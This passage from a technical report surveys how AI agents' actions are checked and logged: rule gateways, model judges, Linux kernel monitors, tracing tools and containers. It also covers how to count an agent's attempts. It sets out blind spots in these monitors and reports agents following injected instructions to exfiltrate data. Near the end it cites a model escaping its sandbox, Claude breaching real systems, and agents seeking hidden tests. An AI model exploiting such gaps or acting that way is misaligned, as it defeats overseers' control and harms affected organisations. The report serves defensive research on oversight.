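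Shell commands are a poor fit for this design. A payment's effect follows from a few fields, but the effect of `./cleanup.sh cache/*.tmp` also depends on what the script does, what the folder contains and how the storage service responds.

### Two tests of checks before execution

Aegis, which Yuan and colleagues presented in March 2026, intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against fixed rules and keeps a log. It modifies the software library through which the agent communicates with its model, so that a tool call in the model's response goes to a separate gateway before the agent can run it. The gateway extracts all text from the call's arguments, including nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and access to sensitive files. It then applies the developer's policies and returns allow, block or pending. A pending call waits up to five minutes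 for a person to decide. Aegis doesn't check calls that bypass the modified library.

The researchers tested Aegis on 48 attacks derived from published security guidance and earlier benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. Three of the attacks hid harmful text inside nested arguments. Aegis found the text at depths of 9 and 20, and treated the argument with 50 levels as suspicious because it was too deep to search completely. The perfect score is limited evidence because both the rules and the attacks come from documented techniques. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

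Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used OR in a condition, as some attacks do. Even a low error rate matters because an agent can make hundreds of calls in one task. If errors were independent and equally likely for every call, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 calls would be 1 − 0.988²⁰⁰, or about 91%. In real tasks, the chance would depend mostly on the number of queries with OR conditions. Aegis added little delay, with a median of about 8 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local machine.

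A second experiment tested a single rule and also measured whether the agent could still do its job. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated bank customers. The agent had to verify a customer's identity before any write, meaning a call that changes something, such as the customer's email address. The paper compared an ordinary agent with two ways of enforcing this order. One used a program that tracked the phase of the conversation and limited the agent to the tools for that phase. The other used a gate that intercepted any write attempted before verification had succeeded and returned a request to verify the customer. All three versions used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and had the relevant bank documents in the prompt.

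| Version | Tasks | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 93 | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Tracking of phases | 90 | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Gate on each write | 96 | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

With the gate, none of the 467 write calls took effect before verification, compared with 1.4% of the ordinary agent's write calls. This is a fairer comparison than the 4.3% figure, which is a share of tasks. The zero is expected, because the gate prevents all early writes if its code is correct and covers every write tool. It also counts only writes that reached the database, not those the agent requested too early.

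The more informative result is that task success showed no clear drop. The difference between 46.2% and 49.0% could easily be due to chance, but assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the data are also compatible with a real loss of about 11 percentage points. The cost per task more than doubled, partly because some conversations became longer.

Tracking phases failed because the program had to infer the current phase. When it was wrong, it could let a write through before the customer had passed verification. The gate only checked whether a verification had succeeded, so it didn't have to infer the phase.

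Lim and colleagues tested the gate only on a model that already rarely broke the rule. Under the same conditions, an ordinary agent with Haiku 4.5 wrote before verification in 41.7% of tasks, and instructions in the prompt reduced this to 15.6%. A gate would reduce it to zero by design, but it would also interrupt that agent far more often than the model they tested, and the effect on task success is unknown. The rate also depends on which model plays the customer. For Qwen3.5-Flash, it fell from 32.0% to 10.4% when the researchers replaced that model.

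### Fixed rules and models as judges

The bank's rule is easy to write as code because it refers to one recorded fact. Many other rules are harder to write this way. For example, whether an agent may delete a folder can depend on what the user asked for, which can't be determined from a list of patterns. Some harnesses therefore have a second model judge the action.

Li and colleagues examined two such judges, the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode and the reviewer in Codex CLI. A script took the agent's place, and gpt-6.1-sol acted as the judge. They first tested five kinds of judge failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an HTTP error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. In all 10 combinations of failure and program, the harness blocked the action, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Claude Code's hooks do the opposite by default and let the call continue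 when a check fails. Developers who use both the monitor and hooks therefore have to set separately how their hooks handle failures.

With a working judge, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions. Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and classified the other, which involved a harmless test file, as irreversible destruction. By the Wilson interval, the true false-refusal rate could be as high as 11% for Codex CLI and 30% for Claude Code. The samples are too small to compare these rates with each other or with Aegis's 1.2%, which was also measured on a different set of actions.

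The experiment included no harmful actions, so it provides no estimate of how many a judge would miss. Li and colleagues argue that this is a concern because the agent controls part of what the judge reads. In both programs, the judge reads the proposed action. In Codex CLI, it also reads tool output and the agent's stated reasons for acting, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent could overwrite. An agent acting on an injected instruction might pass misleading text to its judge along with the action. Fixed rules also check the call's arguments, but an explanation can't change their result. They miss a harmful call when it matches no pattern.

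It makes sense to use code to check conditions that a developer can state exactly, and a model to check the remaining actions. Logging `rule_version` is enough to repeat a fixed rule's decision later, but repeating a model's decision would require logging the model's version, its instructions and everything it received, and a second run might still produce a different answer.

### After the program starts

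The largest gap in this layer is what a permitted command does once it is running. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook runs for shell commands that match `rm *` and denies any that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. The hook would not run for the cleanup command, because the call to `rm` is inside the script. The developer's new rule kept `shared/d.tmp` out of the script's arguments, but the script still contacted the storage service. The only record of that contact is a message that a request timed out.

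A hook that watches Claude Code's editing tools also does not run when a shell command changes the same file. The `FileChanged` event covers changes by any program, but only after they happen, so it can't prevent them. In a repository that uses Git, a system for tracking versions of files, Claude Code can also list the files that changed while a shell command ran. Anthropic describes this list as best effort. It can miss changes or include those of another process, and it leaves out files that Git ignores, which in many projects would include temporary files like those in `cache`. Anthropic advises using the list to decide what to review, not to enforce a policy.

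Even a result that reports success can be wrong about whether a program is still running. Li and colleagues had Claude Code use its tool for stopping background tasks. The tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. The log would contain no separate tool call for any file the process changed after that.

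## Recording shell commands and file writes in the operating system

Hooks on tool calls can't track what a permitted command does once it is running, but the kernel handles the file and network requests of every process the command starts. A record from the operating system can therefore include deletions and connections that don't appear in the tool call. However, it lacks the conversation that led to them, and one tool call can produce thousands of entries.

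### Why a command is not a list of operations

A shell command is a short program, and what it does depends on things the shell looks up while running it. The cleanup example showed this for wildcards. Variables have the same effect:

```text
rm -r "$OUT"/*
```

The command `rm -rf $OUT/*` deletes the contents of the folder `build` if the variable `OUT` contains `build`. If `OUT` is unset, the shell replaces it with an empty string, and `rm` receives the machine's top-level folders. The text in the tool call is the same in both cases.

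The next command has a less obvious effect:

```text
make-report | sort > report.txt
```

The pipe sign, `|`, tells the shell to run `make-report` and `sort` at the same time and pass the output of the first to the second. The `>` sign tells the shell to send the output of `sort` to a file, which the shell opens and empties before `sort` starts. If `make-report` fails immediately, the old report is still lost, although neither program deleted anything.

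A command's text doesn't determine which programs run. The shell looks for `sort` in a list of folders and starts the first match, and a project can put its own folder at the front of the list. A script can start other scripts, download more code or choose its next step based on the result of the last one. A process can also keep running in the background after the tool call returns.

Listing commands to watch for is unreliable. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that monitors only `git` commands, which fails if the agent gets a similar result with a download tool and a shell. NVIDIA notes that agents increasingly write throwaway scripts, and no list can name these in advance. Analysing a command's text beforehand can still help a person decide whether to approve it, but the full list of operations exists only after the processes have run.

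### Five mechanisms in Linux

Linux offers several ways to record or stop operations, and most monitors for agents use one or two of them.

| Mechanism | What it can record | Can it block? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit system | System calls that match a rule, with their return values | No | One or more records for every match |
| Process tracing | Every system call of a traced process, on entry and exit | Yes | The process stops twice per call |
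| Filter with a supervising process | The calls that the filter selects, before they run | Yes | The process waits for each answer |
| Security module such as Landlock | Operations that it refuses | Yes | A short check inside the kernel |
| eBPF program | Events at the points where someone attaches it | At some points | A short program run for every event |

The audit system writes a record when a system call matches a rule, such as a rule for all deletions by a certain account. For the deletion that failed in the cleanup, a shortened record might look like this:

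```text
type=SYSCALL syscall=unlink success=no exit=-13 ppid=4102 pid=4107 uid=1000 exe="/usr/bin/rm"
type=PATH name="shared/d.tmp"
```

The number −13 is the code for `EACCES`. The record includes the process, its parent and the account, but the account distinguishes the agent from the developer only if the agent has its own. The audit system can't block anything. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that monitors based on audit records take time to switch between processes and move data out of the kernel, and that records can be lost when events arrive too quickly.

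Process tracing, the mechanism debuggers use, lets a tracer stop another process whenever it enters or leaves a system call, inspect the arguments, and change or cancel the call. Each stop requires a switch to the tracer and back, so a program that makes many small calls can run several times more slowly. That slowdown is acceptable for a short investigation but rarely for permanent logging.

A system-call filter is a small program that the kernel runs when a process makes a system call. It can base its decision only on the call's number and raw arguments. If an argument is a path, the filter receives the memory address of the text and can't read the text itself. The filter can instead pass the call to a supervising process. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel suspends the calling thread before executing the call and notifies the supervisor, which can read the path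 from the thread's memory. The supervisor then either tells the kernel to execute the call or supplies its own return value. That value can falsely indicate success, so that the program continues as if it had deleted a file that still exists. The manual states that this mechanism is not intended for enforcing a security policy, mainly because of the races described below.

Landlock is a security module, which adds its own access rules to the kernel's usual permission checks. Any process can use it to restrict itself without administrator rights (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The restrictions also apply to every process it starts later, and no restricted process can remove them. A file rule covers a folder and everything below it. A network rule covers a port number, not an address. Landlock could therefore have stopped the web client in the cleanup from making any web connection, but it could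 not have allowed one storage service and refused another on the same port.

Landlock can record the operations it refuses in the audit log, but not the ones it allows. Salaün's example sets a flag that turns on logging for programs started after the restrictions take effect. Without this flag, a harness could restrict itself, start a shell and have no audit record of anything Landlock refused the shell. Developers can also turn off logging for certain expected refusals, but Salaün advises against doing this for whole groups of refusals because it would hide unexpected ones.

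An eBPF program is a small program that an administrator loads into the kernel and attaches to an event, such as the start or end of a kernel function. According to Cui and colleagues, the kernel first analyses the program and rejects it unless the analysis establishes that, for example, the program will end and access only valid memory. At most attachment points the program can only observe, but on a security module's hook it can also refuse the operation. Filtering inside the kernel reduces overhead, because the program can discard irrelevant events before sending anything to an ordinary process.

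### Entry records, exit records and the hooks between them

A record made on entry to a system call shows that a process submitted an operation to the kernel, and a record made on exit shows the result. In the cleanup, a log of entries would contain four similar calls to `unlink`, while a log of successes would contain only three deletions. The calls and their return values are both needed to show that `rm` submitted four deletions and the kernel rejected one. If a process is killed while a call is waiting for the network, the log may contain an entry record with no matching exit record.

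Between entry and exit, an operation passes through several checks, and the position of a hook determines which failures it can record. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) introduced the framework that Linux security modules use, and it includes the code for the kernel function that creates a folder. The function first checks whether the account may create something at that location, and stops if it may not. Otherwise it calls the security module's hook, and if the module allows the operation, the file system creates the folder. A second hook runs only after the folder has been created, and it can't change the result.

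| What happens to the request | Entry record | Hook before creation | Hook after creation | Exit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary permission check refuses it | Yes | Does not run | Does not run | Error |
| The security module refuses it | Yes | Runs and refuses | Does not run | Error |
| The file system fails, for example because the disk is full | Yes | Runs and allows | Does not run | Error |
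| The folder is created | Yes | Runs and allows | Runs | Success |

A logger at the first security hook would therefore miss every request that the ordinary permission check had already refused. Wright and colleagues chose this order to keep the framework simple. The kernel abandons many requests as soon as it detects an error, and calling the module at each of those exits would have required many more hooks. They designed the framework for access control and say it only partly supports auditing. Their shorter paper, *Linux Security Module Framework* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues), describes the same order, in which a request can fail on an ordinary error or permission check before the module receives it.

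The order varies by hook. Linux later gained hooks that receive a file's path, and in the kernel's source code, the path hook for deletions, which Landlock uses, runs before the kernel checks whether the account may write to the folder. A Landlock rule against deleting `shared/d.tmp` could therefore have refused the deletion itself, while a module that relied on the older deletion hook would not have been called. Counting refused operations therefore requires checking the position of each hook separately.

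Several security modules can be active at once. *Linux Security Modules*, the kernel documentation by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, explains that the kernel has a list of modules for each hook and calls them in a configured order. In practice, the kernel stops at the first refusal. eBPF programs usually come last, so an eBPF logger on a security hook can miss an action that another module has refused. Logging the standard system-call entry events can also miss refused calls, because current x86 kernels run system-call filters before those events.

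The error code in an exit record doesn't identify the check that produced it. Landlock and ordinary file permission checks both return `EACCES` when they refuse access to a file, so a reviewer needs Landlock's log entry to tell which check was responsible.

### Checks on arguments that can still change

System-call interposition means checking or recording system calls as they enter the kernel. Tal Garfinkel described its recurring problems in 2003. A monitor outside the kernel has to track what the kernel is doing, and its information can become wrong. It can miss a second route to the same file or service. Refusing a call may also make a program fail in a way its developers never tested.

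Robert Watson examined one of these problems, races, in 2007. A path is text in the process's own memory, so another thread can change it after a monitor reads it but before the kernel does. The monitor's log then contains a different path from the one the kernel used. This affects monitors that only record as well as those that block.

Wright and colleagues had rejected interposition for similar reasons. When a system call arrives, the kernel has not yet found the file that the path refers to, so a monitor has to repeat the search and may get a different answer. Later, when the data reaches the disk, the path is no longer available. They therefore placed the hooks at the point where the kernel has found the file but hasn't yet accessed it.

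Other mechanisms reduce the risk that a path changes between being checked and being used. System-call filters avoid the problem because they don't read the process's memory, but this also means they can't make decisions based on paths. A supervising process can copy the path, open the file itself and hand the open file to the program, so the program uses the same file that the supervisor checked. If the supervisor instead approves the original call, the kernel reads the path again, and it may have changed since the check. Linux man-pages urges caution with that option for this reason. In Landlock, a file rule refers to a folder that the developer has already opened, so giving another folder the same name doesn't make the rule apply to it.

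The second route remains difficult because Linux keeps gaining new interfaces. One of them, `io_uring`, lets a program place many requests in a shared queue, and the kernel can carry them out without a separate system call for each. A monitor that records only the usual read and write calls will miss these requests. Landlock's coverage has also grown in stages. According to Salaün, it could restrict emptying a file from the third version of its interface, TCP connections from the fourth and UDP traffic from the tenth. He recommends that programs leave out restrictions that an older kernel doesn't support. The programs then keep running, but the same sandbox can be weaker on an older kernel, so a log should include the version of Landlock's interface in use.

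### What happens when a program saves a file

Many programs avoid writing directly over an existing file. Suppose an agent uses an editor to replace a 6,000-byte file called `report.txt`. A careful editor writes the new version to a temporary file in the same folder and then changes its name:

| Step | System call | Return value | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open`, `.report.tmp`, create | 3 | An empty temporary file exists, and the program can refer to it as number 3 |
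| 2 | `write`, file 3, 6,000 bytes | 6000 | The kernel has the new text in memory |
| 3 | `fsync`, file 3 | 0 | The storage device has reported the text as saved |
| 4 | `rename`, `.report.tmp` to `report.txt` | 0 | The name `report.txt` now refers to the new file |
| 5 | `fsync`, the folder | 0 | The storage device has reported the change of name as saved |

The old report stays intact until the fourth step. If the disk fills up during the second step, `write` returns an error or a number below 6,000, and a well-written editor stops there. If `write` succeeds, other programs can read the new text in the temporary file, but the text isn't guaranteed to survive a power failure because the kernel may not have passed it to the disk yet.

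A rename within the same file system happens all at once, so another program that opens `report.txt` finds either the complete old version or the complete new one. If the power fails between the fourth and fifth steps, the name might refer to either version afterward.

This sequence can mislead someone who searches a log for writes to `report.txt` and finds none. The only write went to `.report.tmp`, a name that no longer exists, and `report.txt` appears only in the rename. To reconstruct the change, a reviewer has to connect the write and the rename through the file's inode, the internal record that Linux uses to identify a file and that stays the same when the name changes. Replacing a file this way, like deleting it, normally depends on the folder's permissions, so making `report.txt` read-only would not protect it here.

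A less careful program might open `report.txt` directly in a mode that empties it:

| Step | System call | Return value | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open`, `report.txt`, write and empty | 3 | The old text is gone |
| 2 | `write`, file 3, 6,000 bytes | 6000 | The kernel has the new text in memory |

If the program crashes after `open` empties the report but before `write` adds the new contents, the report is left empty. A log that covers only `write` would have no entry, even though the user has lost the file's contents. A log that includes `open` needs to record the mode as well as the path, because otherwise this call looks much like an ordinary request to open the file. Landlock treats emptying a file as a separate right, so a developer can distinguish the two cases on kernels that support that right.

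Writes to memory-mapped files are harder to record. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its own memory, then change the file by changing that memory with ordinary processor instructions, without a system call for each write. The kernel saves the changed parts to disk later. A log of system calls contains the request to map the file, but not whether the program changed any bytes, which ones or when.

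Security hooks have the same limitation. In the shorter paper by Wright and colleagues, a module can check a file's permissions again at every ordinary read or write, but not at every access to mapped memory, because the kernel changes this required seemed too invasive. The module can still refuse the initial mapping or a later request to make it writable. To avoid missing changes, a monitor should therefore count a shared, writable mapping as a possible write and compare the file's contents before and after. The comparison would show that the file had changed, but not which process changed it if several had mapped it.

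### Linking kernel events to an agent

A kernel record for an agent is most useful if someone can connect its entries to the agent's requests. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to do this without changing the agent's code. Some of its eBPF programs attach to the encryption library and read the harness's messages to the model before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted. Others record new processes and selected system calls, such as those that open files or network connections.

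AgentSight connects the two sources using three kinds of evidence. It tracks which process started which, so it can attribute a program to the agent even when that program runs several levels below the harness. It looks for operations that follow a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also compares the text of the response with the arguments of later system calls, looking for matches such as a shared file name. A second language model then reads the combined record and assesses whether the behaviour looks suspicious.

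For the cleanup command, this evidence is stronger for some operations than for others. The name `cleanup.sh` appears both in the model's response and in the call that starts the script, so that match is strong. The names `cache/a.tmp` and `shared/d.tmp` don't appear in the response, and the web client could start after the time window if the script took long enough. Those operations would then be traceable only through the record of parent processes, which shows which agent they came from but might not show which tool call if the agent had several running.

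Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three case studies. In the first, an agent had to build a software project whose README led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The merged record covered the attack from the web page visit to the outgoing data, and the second model gave it a high attack score. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a search with the same incorrect arguments. In the third, six coding agents sometimes blocked each other by locking files, and AgentSight's record contained 3,153 events after merging.

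These cases show that the method can connect a model's messages to operations several processes away, but the paper doesn't report how often it misses links or raises false alarms on harmless tasks. The paper also doesn't describe how AgentSight records return values. Probes that run only when a system call begins can't capture the return value, so they can't distinguish refused operations from successful ones.

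Tasks took an average of 2.9% longer with AgentSight. Reading through a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling the repository 0.4%. The tests ran Claude Code three times with the monitor and three times without it. In the writing task, the difference was 1.1 seconds out of about 23. A few slower replies from the model could account for that, so the individual percentages are not very informative.

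Agent-Warden connects operations to an agent's processes, not to particular prompts or tool calls. Cui and colleagues start by marking the agent's main process, and the mark spreads by four rules. A new process inherits it from its parent. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file, and an unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked too. A file's mark belongs to its inode, so it survives when a temporary file is renamed.

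This lets Agent-Warden trace an agent's influence through a file to a program that the agent never started. In an earlier example, an agent wrote a script that another program ran at midnight. A record of parent processes would not connect the agent to that program, but Agent-Warden can when the program reads the script, provided the kernel still has the file's inode in memory. A restart or a severe memory shortage would erase the mark.

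The experiment used a similar, shorter chain. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Langfuse, a platform that records events inside the agent's application, had no record of the second half. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions of the program on each of two machines. The researchers designed the chain for the test and knew what the result should be. The perfect score shows that the rules work reliably for this sequence, but it doesn't measure how many links Agent-Warden would miss in an agent's everyday work.

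Agent-Warden deliberately leaves out failed file operations, which is its most important omission for a study of attempts. It checks each read, write and rename on return and keeps only those that succeeded, because a refused write passes no data to the file. That is sensible for tracing influence, but it leaves the file history with the same gap as a tool-call log written only after execution.

Agent-Warden records events but doesn't block them. It tracks six operations: starting a process, replacing its program, ending it, and reading, writing or renaming a file. It doesn't track deletions or network connections, so in the cleanup it would have recorded the four processes but neither the three successful deletions nor the request to the storage service. Cui and colleagues also state that it can't record `io_uring` operations or writes through mapped memory.

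The marks can also spread too far. If a backup program reads one file that the agent wrote, the program and every file it writes afterwards are marked. A mark means only that the agent could have influenced a file, which may contain none of the agent's data.

Cui and colleagues measured the overhead with a script that repeated a cycle of process starts, file operations and renames 1,000 times. On an ordinary desktop processor, the two versions of Agent-Warden added 0.2% and 1.1% to the running time. On a slower ARM processor, each added 3.5%. The figures are averages of 90 rounds, and the 0.2% is not clearly different from zero. They are hard to compare with AgentSight's because Agent-Warden's test consisted almost entirely of operations it had to process, while some of AgentSight's tests included long waits for a model, which can lower a monitor's percentage overhead.

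### Confining tool servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits what tool servers can do instead of tracing their operations afterwards. Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's permissions. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in its own Docker container.

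The container includes only the approved folders and environment variables (settings that programs inherit, which often contain passwords). A firewall blocks connections to all but the approved addresses. AgentBound doesn't have to link each operation to a request, because everything inside the container belongs to one server. This design is simple and robust, but the limits are the same for every request to that server. If a server may write to a folder for one task, the container doesn't stop it from writing there during another.

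The firewall filters traffic by IP address. AgentBound looks up each approved host name once, at the start, and allows the addresses it finds. The server loses access to a service that later moves to a new address, and the firewall can't distinguish between services that share an address. AgentBound also installs the server's software before it turns on the network limits, so the limits don't cover code that runs during installation.

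Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal a private key. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. When AgentBound blocked the network, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server could not read the key. They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. Nine attacks depended on forbidden files, commands or addresses, and they count all nine as prevented, although one server combined several attacks and AgentBound could stop only some of them.

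The remaining five attacks stayed within the permissions or did not involve system resources. In one, a clock tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made through a different tool. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, so the container had no rule against the redirected ones. In another, a database query contained harmful text, but the server needed access to that database to work. Stopping these attacks requires checking what a request means, which restrictions on files and addresses can't do. The researchers wrote some of the manifests themselves while testing the servers, so the results show what good manifests can achieve but don't measure how well ordinary users would choose permissions.

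AgentBound uses language models to draft a server's manifest from its code. The researchers sent 96 of these drafts to the servers' developers, most of whom never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 clear answers, 17 of which accepted the manifest. In a separate test against 48 handwritten manifests, the generated versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working properly. The six unnecessary permissions are more of a security concern because nobody would notice them in normal use.

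Most of the delay came when a server started. Across five servers, the container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds, not counting software installation. After that, the average operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. This would hardly affect an agent that waits seconds for each model response.

This kind of confinement can make attempts harder to recognise. If a server tries to open a key file outside its approved folders, the kernel returns "no such file" instead of "permission denied", because the file doesn't exist inside the container. A mistyped file name produces the same error. To identify the request as an attempt to read the key, a reviewer would have to see the requested path in a log and know which files the container had left out.

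## What counts as an attempt

Anyone who counts attempts must decide in advance whether to include mistyped file names as well as searches for private keys, and what else to record so that readers can tell them apart. This report uses a broad definition, in which an attempt is any operation submitted to the layer that would carry it out, whatever the outcome.

### The states of an operation

| State | Condition | Example from the cleanup task |
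|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has described or requested the operation, but the layer has not received it | The model writes that it will run `cleanup.sh` |
| Attempted | The layer has received the operation | `rm` asks the kernel to delete `shared/d.tmp` |
| Blocked | A rule or permission check at that layer refused it | The kernel returns "permission denied" |
| Allowed but failed | No rule refused it, but it did not work | Another program has already deleted a file, so the kernel returns "no such file" |
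| Completed | The layer carried it out | The kernel removes `cache/a.tmp` |
| Unknown | The evidence does not settle the outcome | The request to delete the backups times out |

"Attempted" covers the four states below it in the table, so at any one layer:

attempts = blocked + failed + completed + unknown

If a log leaves out any of these four, it covers only some attempts. A gap in the log, for instance, can also make it unclear whether the layer received an operation. These uncertain cases have to be counted separately from attempts and non-attempts, and the total number of attempts has to be given as a range.

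Many programs report refusals and other failures in similar words, but the difference affects how to interpret a retry. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language models as long-term personal assistants, contacting a certain recipient on day 46 returns the error "unknown stakeholder", and the same request succeeds on day 47, when the recipient becomes available. Logging the first request as blocked would make the retry look like persistence against a rule, when the first request was only a day early. Similarly, a tool call with a missing argument is a failed attempt at the harness, because the harness received it and no rule refused it.

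### The same command at three layers

The opening example of the cleanup left open whether the agent had tried to run one script or to delete four files. Both descriptions are correct, each at a different layer:

| Layer | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One, to run a script | Completed |
| Kernel | Four, to delete files | Three completed, one blocked |
| Storage service | Possibly one, to delete backups | Unknown |

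If the developer had declined the command, there would have been one blocked attempt at the harness and none at the kernel, so a kernel log would not show it. Conversely, the attempt to delete `shared/d.tmp` occurred at the kernel but does not appear in any tool call, because the agent never mentioned that file. "The agent's processes attempted four deletions at the kernel" is clearer than "the agent tried to delete four files", which suggests that the agent chose those files.

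The case is slightly more complicated when a hook changes a call. The agent had already submitted the broader command to the harness when the developer's rule replaced `*/*.tmp` with `cache/*.tmp`, so the broader command is a blocked attempt. The hook produced the narrower command, but the deletions still come from the agent's processes.

### Attempt, breach, knowledge and intent

Reports about agents often use "attempted", "violated", "knew" and "wanted" as if each implied the next. They are answers to separate questions, and each needs its own evidence:

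| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Attempt: did the layer receive the operation? | A log made at that layer |
| Breach: did the operation break a rule in force at the time? | The text of the rule, in the version that applied |
| Knowledge: had the agent received the rule, or could it infer it? | Everything in the model's input before the call |
| Intent: what was the operation for? | The task, the model's stated reasoning, and what it did next |

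A check can block an attempt that is not a breach. The six database queries that Aegis wrongly flagged, for example, broke no rule that anyone had meant to set. Checks can also miss a breach if they don't cover the route that the agent used.

Whether a blocked operation is evidence of disobedience depends on whether the agent knew the rule. A forbidden operation suggests that an agent disregards rules it knows about only if such an agent is more likely to submit it than an obedient one, and the evidence is stronger the larger the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operation is a convenient way to do the task. If both kinds of agent know the rule, the disobedient one submits the operation in 60% of runs and the obedient one in 2%, by mistake. The ratio is 30, so a single blocked attempt is strong evidence of disobedience. If neither has any way of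 knowing the rule, both submit the operation in 60% of runs, and even a hundred blocked attempts would be no evidence of disobedience, though they would be a good reason to tell the agent about the rule.

An agent can also infer a rule it has not read, either from a tool's description or from an error message that names a policy. If an agent requests a file again after a refusal, the second request is stronger evidence of disobedience than the first, provided the refusal gave a reason and not just "Operation failed". A record used to support a claim of disobedience should show, in order, what the agent had received before each attempt.

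Two reported cases differ in whether the model had an explicit rule to disobey. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish them on GitHub. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, and nobody had set limits on what it could access. A configuration error had left the internet connected, and Claude got into the production systems of three organisations. This second breach was arguably more serious, although Claude had no explicit rule to disobey.

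The Claude case also shows that a model can infer a rule correctly but be wrong about the facts that make it apply. According to IST, Claude noted in its reasoning during one run that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet and "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

Some studies infer intent from an attempt alone. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They labelled the outcome "Intent only" when an agent requested a transfer of $2,000 and the simulation blocked it. The prompt had stated the limit, so the agent had that information, but it might have lost track of it or been relying on the bank to reject anything improper. "Attempt only" would have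 been accurate whatever the explanation.

### Two published definitions

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that builds text games in which a language model has an opportunity for behaviour such as deceiving or betraying another player. A second model reads the record of each game and judges separately whether the behaviour was attempted, executed and successful. An attempt is a concrete try at the behaviour, including one that failed or that the game rejected. Execution means that the defined action took place, and success means that it had its defined consequence. Each verdict can be yes, no or insufficient evidence, and the judge must cite recorded events for a yes or no.

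One of their games shows why attempt and execution need separate verdicts. A player with 100 coins bids on three items, and the original rules reject any set of bids that totals more than 100. The judge found an attempt to exploit a loophole in two of 15 games, and execution in none. In an altered version, which checked each bid separately and told the player so, both numbers rose to 13 of 15. Scoring only execution would have missed the two attempts in the original version.

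When a question can be answered from the game's data, both a program and the judge check it. The final score is 1 if the program's verdict *M* is 1, and otherwise it is the judge's verdict *S*. The program can therefore change a "no" from the judge to a "yes", but not the reverse, because many behaviours leave no trace that a program can detect.

Gu and colleagues' validation step also requires that the player's instructions state the relevant norms, and the judge may credit the player only with information it could see. Players can still misunderstand that information. In a game called Lantern Berths, a model repeatedly misread the number of players at a location as a payoff, concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and tried to recruit others in response. The judge can count this as an attempt at covert coordination even though it resulted from a misreading of the rules.

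Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a label makes the results less tidy but more informative. Of 3,060 scheduled games, 2,687 had a definite label for attempts, and the average attempt rate across six behaviours was 45.2%. The rest had no definite label because of errors, refusals, unfinished games or insufficient evidence. Counting every missing label as "no" gives 40.6%, and counting every one as "yes" gives 53.8%. *OptionWorld* also reports unauthorised attempts as ranges, such as 15 to 29 among 753 actions in one scheduling test. Another set of 692 actions had no confirmed unauthorised attempts but 24 unresolved ones, so reporting zero would have concealed that the true share could be as high as 3.5%.

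Even a careful rubric leaves room for disagreement. The judge agreed with a human reviewer about attempts in 49 of 57 games (86%), and a second reviewer agreed with the first in 17 of 20 (85%). On this small sample, the judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, takes a more mechanical approach. Its agents must rebuild an application by using a running copy of it, and could cheat by obtaining the original's source code or the hidden tests. Four detectors flag operations that would help an agent cheat: connecting to the outside network, accessing protected paths, taking apart the installed application, and gaining higher privileges. Every executed operation that matches a detector counts as an attempt, whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked, and repeats count separately. The paper reports the mean number of attempts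 per run, with each computing platform weighted equally.

The paper states that this figure does not establish that access succeeded, that the agent had malicious intent, or that it knew it was being evaluated. This caution is justified because a detector compares an operation with a pattern and has no information about its purpose. An agent that tries to download an ordinary software library out of habit could trigger the network detector just as easily as one looking for the original source code.

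The models also rank differently across the four categories, which a single total would have hidden. GLM-5.3 had the highest mean in every category, and its rate of network attempts was 1.57 times the next highest. GPT-6 Astra came second on network attempts but last of the four models on protected paths.

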